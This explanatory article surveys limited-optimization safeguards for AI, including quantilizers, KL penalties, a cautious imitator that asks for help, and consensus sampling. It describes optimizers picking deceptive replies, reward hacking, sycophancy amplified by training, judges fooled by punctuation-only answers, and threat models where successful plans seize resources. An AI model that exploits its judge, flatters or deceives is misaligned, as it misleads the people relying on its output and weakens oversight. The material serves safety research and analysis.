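Cohen and colleagues propose a different baseline, which replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses an imitator from their earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which studied imitation without any reward. This imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

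Suppose two hypotheses about the person in the running example remain plausible:

| Reply | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Excellent | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Deceptive | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ask the person | | | 0.9% |

The deceptive reply is back at its true frequency, although the imitator hasn't identified the correct hypothesis. Suppose an optimizer can make each reply at most ten times as likely as the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. It would give the excellent reply 99% of the time and the deceptive one 1%, and the optimizer's true value would again be 6.9. If the person never deceived anyone under a third plausible hypothesis, the optimizer could not use the deceptive reply at all.

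To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the imitator ranks them by current weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, which makes the imitator more cautious.

The guarantee requires the true description of the person to be among the initial hypotheses, with some weight w. If α is less than δw, the true description stays on the plausible list forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the real person would. Any system's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. If the person would never do something, neither will a system within the limit.

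Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. No computer model describes a person exactly, and designers have to estimate w to choose α. The 2022 paper offers no general method for this and names these two assumptions as its main weaknesses.

The imitator can also restrict an optimizer too much. If every action seems impossible under at least one plausible hypothesis, the optimizer has no action left to take. Cohen and colleagues would let it decline to act and, ideally, ask the person instead.

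They also acknowledge that staying close to human behavior may limit what a very capable system can achieve. Readers in the online discussion disagreed about how serious this is. One said the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what a person couldn't. Another pointed out that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never take some of the steps that led to it.

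### How often it would have to ask

An imitator that always asked for help would be safe but useless. In the 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall toward zero, although the requests may never stop entirely.

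The paper tests the imitator in a toy simulation of a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator has about half a million hypotheses about how often the human agent chooses each feature. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the usual pattern. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. Clients need a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. No client left in any of 20 runs.

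The theoretical bound is much less encouraging. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 10⁵⁰ for this example, which is too large to indicate how well the imitator performs. The toy hypotheses also include an exact description of the human agent, which a designer couldn't count on with a real person.

The discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that introduced the imitator, focused mainly on how many questions the imitator would have to ask. One reader described roughly this worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, and each wrong one makes its dangerous prediction on a different decision. Some plausible hypothesis then disagrees with the others every time, and each answer from the person may eliminate only one, so the imitator might have to ask about 1,000 times. If the true description of a person starts with a weight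 of one in 2 to the power of 10¹⁴, as the reader thought possible, the number of questions would be unmanageable.

In their reply, the imitator's developers accepted the worst case but called it "preposterous" as a picture of the real world. Ordinary observations would rule out most wrong hypotheses, perhaps half of them at a time, so the weight on the true description would grow quickly. The risk then depends on how much weight remains on hypotheses that predict well but turn dangerous at a chosen moment, compared with the weight on the true description.

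Another participant sketched a method that uses this ratio. In a simplified case with two possible actions and a person who always acts predictably, the method needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the most total initial weight the dangerous hypotheses can have and δ is the least the true one can have. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 17 questions instead of as many as 1,000. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that this solved the simplified case but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more for a powerful predictor, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

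### Attempts to make the idea practical

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have built a practical version of this imitator or tested it as a baseline for an optimizer. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it because there is no known way to approximate it efficiently. Other researchers have developed parts of the idea.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the long list of hypotheses with a measure of how similar two situations are. The agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the agent asks for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

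But the guaranteed improvement can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. An optimizer's baseline also needs a cap on each action's probability, which the theorem doesn't provide because it compares the agent's reward with the mentor's.

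Robots already use a simpler form of asking for help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) study robots that use an imitation-trained policy to propose actions and a vision-language model to choose among them. The robots can ask a person for help when they are uncertain. Tests in simulation and on hardware show that such requests can work during a task, but a robot can ask only if it recognizes that it is uncertain.

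The runnable method closest to the cautious imitator is consensus sampling, which combines k models (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*). It picks one of the models at random and draws a candidate output from it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it gives no answer. When s is 1, the chance that the method returns a given output is proportional to the lowest probability any model gives that output, much as with the cautious imitator.

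Suppose two models give the deceptive reply 0.1% of the time and a third gives it every time. With s = 2, the method accepts a deceptive candidate only about 0.3% of the time, because the other two models assign it such a low probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if no one knows which models those are.

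In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, while consensus sampling never did. Consensus sampling gave no answer for 37% of the prompts when R was 1 and answered all of them when R was 4. The test was easy because the bad source gave all its probability to its own picture and the other sources gave that picture almost none.

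The method may usually give no answer for long pieces of text, because even harmless language models may rarely agree on the probability of a whole reply. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. If all three models in the example gave the deceptive reply 1% of the time, they would agree, and a 0.1-quantilizer built on their consensus would still choose it 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a group of models where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis.

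## Is limited optimization the main protection?

Limits on optimization protect less when the baseline is only a prediction of human behavior, as Cohen and colleagues showed. Even with an exact baseline, something other than the limit may be doing most of the work. The argument that limits are the main protection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every approval model overrates some bad actions.
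2. The worst of these actions are rare in human behavior.
3. The more strongly an agent selects for approval, the likelier it is to take one of them.
4. No other safeguard holds when selection is unlimited.
5. Limiting selection is therefore the main protection.

The quantilizer's bound supports this argument, as do experiments in which true reward rises and then falls. But each premise has exceptions, which point to other sources of protection.

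### If the designer repairs the judge

Suppose the designer in the running example discovers the deceptive reply and retrains the approval model, which now rates the reply 1 instead of 10. Nothing else changes.

| Method | True value with the original judge | True value with the repaired judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Best of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 6.9 | 7.97 |
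| Maximization | −100 | 8 |

Maximization goes from the worst method to the best. The judge's score for the deceptive reply is still off by 101 points, almost as much as before, but the excellent reply now has the top score. A maximizer only needs the judge to rank a good action first, and the judge's other scores can be badly off.

Researchers have begun to automate such repairs. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write poor, unusual responses that a reward model scores highly. They add these responses to the reward model's training data. The repaired reward models made later chatbot training more stable and reduced reward hacking.

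*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Chatbots trained against repaired reward models tended to stay closer to their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token, than chatbots trained against ordinary ones, and an AI judge preferred their replies. Some of the drift that a KL penalty is meant to limit may therefore come from flaws in the reward model.

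A defender of limited optimization can reply that these repairs cover only the errors someone has found. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers that were only punctuation up to 35% of the time. Retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers in the test, but a strong optimizer could look for one outside the test. Yu and colleagues consider listing every possible exploit intractable, although collecting examples of good answers is fairly easy.

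Ordinary accuracy tests don't settle the question either. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge's agreement with reference labels can improve while a small class of exploitable mistakes remains.

Suppose the person also writes a second kind of deceptive reply, once in a million replies, with a modeled approval of 9 and a true value of −100. The designer would have to inspect about 3 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. A maximizer would send it every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would send it once in 100,000 replies, which lowers its average true value by only about 0.001 points.

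If ε is the probability that such a reply remains after the repair, maximization has an expected true value of 8 − 108ε. This exceeds the quantilizer's 7.97 only when ε is below about 0.0003, so the designer would have to be more than 99.97% sure that the repair was complete. The required confidence is so high because quantilizing lowers the expected value by only 0.03 when a tenth of the person's replies are excellent. If only 0.1% were excellent and ordinary replies made up the difference, the quantilizer would average about 5.0, and about 97% confidence would justify maximization.

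A designer can gain confidence in a judge faster by searching for exploits than by sampling ordinary replies. If a strong search fails to fool the judge, that is evidence that the judge is secure, although an agent in use might search harder or differently. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident for a judge somewhat more intelligent than the agent. These are personal estimates, but they concern capable systems, where the argument matters most.

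Repairing the judge and limiting optimization also work together, since the repaired judge improved every limited method in the table. Arbital's *Mild optimization* recommends using both. It describes limited optimization as a way to reduce the demands on other parts of a system, but warns designers not to tolerate known flaws or deliberately rely on a fallback.

### A safeguard that survives unlimited selection

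Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from a reply's score when the reply looks unusual. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this safeguard can work however many candidate replies a system considers. As the number of candidates grows without limit, the difference in value between the best candidate and the chosen one approaches zero as a fraction of the best one's value.

At least in theory, this result contradicts the premise that no other safeguard keeps working under unlimited selection. The theorem assumes that true reward is a linear function and that the networks satisfy several strong conditions.

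In practice, the penalty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy with selection by the reward model alone peaked at 11.5% and fell to 8.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 12.3% and fell to 10.1%. The researchers had trained the penalty only on school mathematics, so its benefit carried over to new problems to some extent.

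This changes what the search looks for without changing how strong the search is, though a defender of limits could still call it another kind of limit because it discourages atypical replies. Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative, because they penalize unusual replies equally whether or not the judge is likely to be wrong about them.

### Errors that people make often

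Limits on optimization work best against exploits that people rarely produce. Suppose instead that half of the person's ordinary replies are flattery, which has a modeled approval of 9 and a true value of 3. Flattery then makes up 30% of all replies, and the original deceptive reply still makes up 0.1%.

| q | Share of flattery | Modeled approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 30% | 5.6 | 3.7 |
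| 0.7 | 43% | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer now does worse than imitation because flattery scores higher than excellent work and is common enough to fill almost the whole top tenth of replies. A very weak quantilizer, with q = 0.7, still improves on imitation, but only because it discards careless replies.

The quantilizer's bound still holds here but is of little use. The person's average hidden cost is about 1.9 points, so the bound for q = 0.1 allows an average hidden cost of up to 19 points, even though no score exceeds 10. The deceptive reply is still by far the worst single reply, consistent with the argument, but flattery now contributes more to the 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden cost, about 5.9 points compared with 1.1 for deception.

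*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why even weak optimization can have this effect. The paper studies how often a model agrees with a false belief the user stated or implied. Optimization makes such agreement more common when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring replies.

When the KL penalty is strong, and optimization therefore weak, the condition is simply that agreeing replies score higher on average than the others. If p is the original share of agreeing replies, g is the difference in average score and β is the price of divergence in points per nat, the share rises by approximately

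p(1 − p)g/β.

The same formula applies to flattery in the example. Flattering replies score 9 and the others average about 4.1, so g is about 4.9. With a high penalty of β = 10, the formula predicts that the share of flattering replies rises from 30% to about 40%, with a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats. Choosing the higher-scoring of two replies raises the share to 51%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, so weak optimization changes such a model little, even if its judge favors agreement. Stronger optimization can have a larger effect, because a few rare replies with extremely high scores may come to dominate. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that this changed the model's behavior in every configuration they considered.

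Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, using the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its original rate. Among all policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one that ordinary training would produce. The model can still improve in other ways, but any flattery it started with may remain.

Defenders of limits can reasonably respond that common errors are the easiest to find. A sample of 100 replies would contain about 30 flattering ones. If the designer corrected the score of those replies to 3, the 0.1-quantilizer's average would return to 6.9. On this view, testing removes the common errors, and limits protect against the rare ones it misses.

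This division of labor requires someone who can recognize the common errors. If the people checking the replies also enjoy flattery, a larger sample will only confirm the mistake. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to raters' preferences. In their analysis, optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it.

### How far an agent moves and where it goes

Stronger selection makes an exploit more likely only if the judge's errors favor the exploit. Wahi gives a simple case where they don't, in which a judge overrates every action by the same amount. The judge still ranks the actions perfectly, so more selection cannot make the average result worse.

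Distance from the base distribution is also a poor way to compare methods. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the judge scores the second 1 and the others 0. One method shifts probability to the first output, so the three probabilities become 70%, 15% and 15%. Its KL divergence is 0.28 nats, and the judge's average overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A second method raises the probability of the overrated output to 40% and lowers that of the third to 27%. Its KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, but the average overestimate rises to 0.4.

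A larger example from the same paper shows how this affects true value. Wahi assigns five outputs the following values and compares two judges:

| Output | Base probability | True value | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

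Judge A overrates rare outputs, as the argument for limits assumes. As n grows, average true value under best-of-n selection rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10. Judge B's worst error is on the most common output, and true value falls from the start, reaching 0.18 when n is 2.

Wahi also tests a restricted method that stands in for changes to a system's prompt. It can only shift probability along one fixed scale, and by a limited amount. With judge A, it moves 1.2 nats from the base distribution and raises true value to 0.60. With judge B, it moves only 0.44 nats but lowers true value to 0.04, because the exploit was already common.

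A small change can satisfy a judge without improving the work. Wahi reports that after one prompt revision adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

None of this refutes the claim that limits reduce the worst case for a given method. If a larger budget allows everything a smaller one did, the largest possible overestimate can only stay the same or grow. Distance also sets a ceiling. If the judge's errors span a range of M points, a KL divergence of D nats can raise the average overestimate by at most

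M√(D/2).

In the running example, M is 110. To guarantee that the overestimate grows by no more than 1 point, a designer would have to keep the divergence below about 0.00017 nats, which allows almost no improvement. If the errors spanned only 2 points, the designer could let the divergence reach 0.5 nats with the same guarantee, so a judge without enormous errors allows much more optimization.

Exploitation also depends on what the agent has to gain. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a vulnerable helper model, such as a judge, if the helper's output directly supplies the main system's training signal, and less likely if the main system's goal is largely independent of that output. MONA uses this kind of protection by removing the reward for setting up a later exploit,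 without weakening the search within each step.

### Weak search or a human starting point

A quantilizer combines a weak search with a base distribution of human actions. To see what each contributes, suppose a household robot has to make coffee and is scored only on whether it succeeds. People steering it with a joystick make coffee half the time and scald someone once in 10,000 attempts. Random motor commands almost always leave the robot twitching on the floor. They make coffee once in a trillion attempts, and a tenth of those successes also scald someone.

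| Base distribution | q | Makes coffee | Scalds someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steering | 0.25 | Always | At most 0.04% of the time |
| Random commands | 0.25 | Almost never | Almost never |
| Random commands | One in a trillion | Always | 10% of the time |

With q = 0.25, both robots apply only 2 bits of selection. The robot that starts from random commands is harmless because it accomplishes nothing. Making it useful would take 40 bits, which would also make dangerous successes common. The other robot starts from human steering, which makes success common enough for a weak search to find and makes injuries rare among the successes.

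Human actions therefore provide much of the protection in a useful quantilizer. Carey's experiments also suggest that they matter a great deal, since plain imitation avoided the worst failures too, and quantilizers outperformed it in only one of three tasks. But restricting a system to human actions isn't enough alone. In the running example, a maximizer that can only send replies the person might write still sends the deceptive one every time.

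MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* applies similar reasoning to much harder tasks. It considers a plan chosen at random from all written plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces a working brain. The essay argues that such a plan would very probably kill everyone, because most successful plans gather resources and remove potential threats. So choosing at random among successful plans, rather than searching for the highest-scoring one, isn't enough for safety. But requiring a plan to succeed at such a difficult task is already a very strong form of selection.

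The essay also expresses doubt that training on human data would give a safe base distribution for these tasks. A system able to imitate people that well might be an alien optimization process that happens to predict them. Cohen and Hutter dispute this in arguing that imitation is safe, but their argument covers systems that act as people would, and no person could carry out such a project alone.

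A human base distribution can also become less safe as people's habits change. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its limits when it improves itself or builds another agent.

A quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer while people rarely build them. But suppose 10% of people would hand a task to an AI agent that maximizes a score, and that doing so gets the best-scoring results. A 0.1-quantilizer would then hand over the task every time, and its own limit on optimization would not apply to the agent.

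### Agents that don't aim for a high score

TurnTrout argues instead that the mistake is to build an agent whose goal is a high evaluation. For example, a mother who wants her child to work hard at school could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or about working hard. A child who cares about her evaluation has a reason to look for ways to fool his model of her. A child who cares about working hard might still misjudge a plan, but he gains nothing by searching for plans that he would misjudge.

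By this reasoning, limiting optimization leaves the underlying problem in place. TurnTrout lists approval-directed agents among the designs to abandon, except those that choose from a small set of actions. If the possible actions include descriptions a few paragraphs long, TurnTrout expects a smart agent to find some that deceive the judge. The running example is consistent with this, since a judge could check four fixed replies one by one but not every possible reply.

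A commenter on TurnTrout's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* objected that people fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies even though they do not try to fool themselves. Some of these ideas come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and so might come across as many harmful ideas.

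TurnTrout accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than expected but maintained that an agent should not be motivated to seek them out. The diagnosis also leaves unsolved the hard problem of giving an agent the right values instead of a goal of high ratings. TurnTrout acknowledged that such an agent would be deadly if its values were bad.

### The cost of limits and the pressure to drop them

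A cap on rare actions also limits good ones, because it does not distinguish good rare actions from bad ones. *Mild optimization* raises a similar concern about the long run. If good outcomes are currently very improbable, a quantilizer may fall short of them by design.

Developers with competitors may be unwilling to accept this drawback. A reader of TurnTrout's essay argued that an AI that doesn't maximize "will lose a fair fight", such as economic competition, against an equally capable one that does. TurnTrout replied that maximizing over every possible plan is wasteful, because the agent has to defend its own judgment against the misleading plans its search turns up. It would be more efficient never to consider most of those plans.

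Another reader argued that strict maximization also plans poorly under uncertainty, because it selects for errors in the estimates, and preferred softer rules that make higher-scoring actions more likely without always choosing the top one. The first reader answered that a soft rule makes little difference when one option scores vastly higher than the rest. A KL penalty has this weakness. If the deceptive reply scored 100 instead of 10, a KL-penalized optimizer with β = 2 would send it almost every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would still send it 1% of the time.

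The competitive pressure to drop limits depends on the task. With the repaired judge, a maximizer beats a 0.1-quantilizer by only 0.03 points when excellent replies are common, but by about 3 points when they make up 0.1% of human work. Developers therefore have the most to gain from dropping limits for tasks that people seldom do well, which are also the tasks for which they might most want advanced AI.

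The pressure to loosen the limit can also act gradually. Demski and Garrabrant compare a quantilizer's risk level to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A company that measures only approval will see a small gain each time it loosens the limit.

### How limited choices accumulate

Even if nobody loosens the limit, repeated use can add up to strong optimization. Suppose a developer samples replies with a 0.1-quantilizer, trains a new model to imitate them, and uses that model as the next base distribution. In the original running example, deceptive replies make up 1% of the output after the first round, 10% after the second and 100% after the third, which is the same result as maximization. With best-of-10 instead, the share rises to 1%, 9.5% and then 63%, exactly the share that a single best-of-1,000 would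 produce.

The effects of different methods can also compound. Wahi notes that a revised prompt may make an exploit more common before a judge selects among the replies. If the prompt raises the deceptive reply's frequency from 0.1% to 1%, best-of-10 raises it further, to 9.6%. The usual KL bound for best-of-10 would still hold, but only relative to the model with the revised prompt. Training a new model on the selected replies could then make the exploit permanent.

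Limits on the size of each change have the same gap, since many small edits to a prompt can add up to a lot of information about the judge. To prevent this, a developer can measure every round against the original human behavior. If no reply may exceed ten times its original probability, the deceptive reply stays at or below 1% however many rounds follow. The system also stops improving once it reaches the best policy within that cap, so a developer who wants further gains has to raise the cap or find a better judge.
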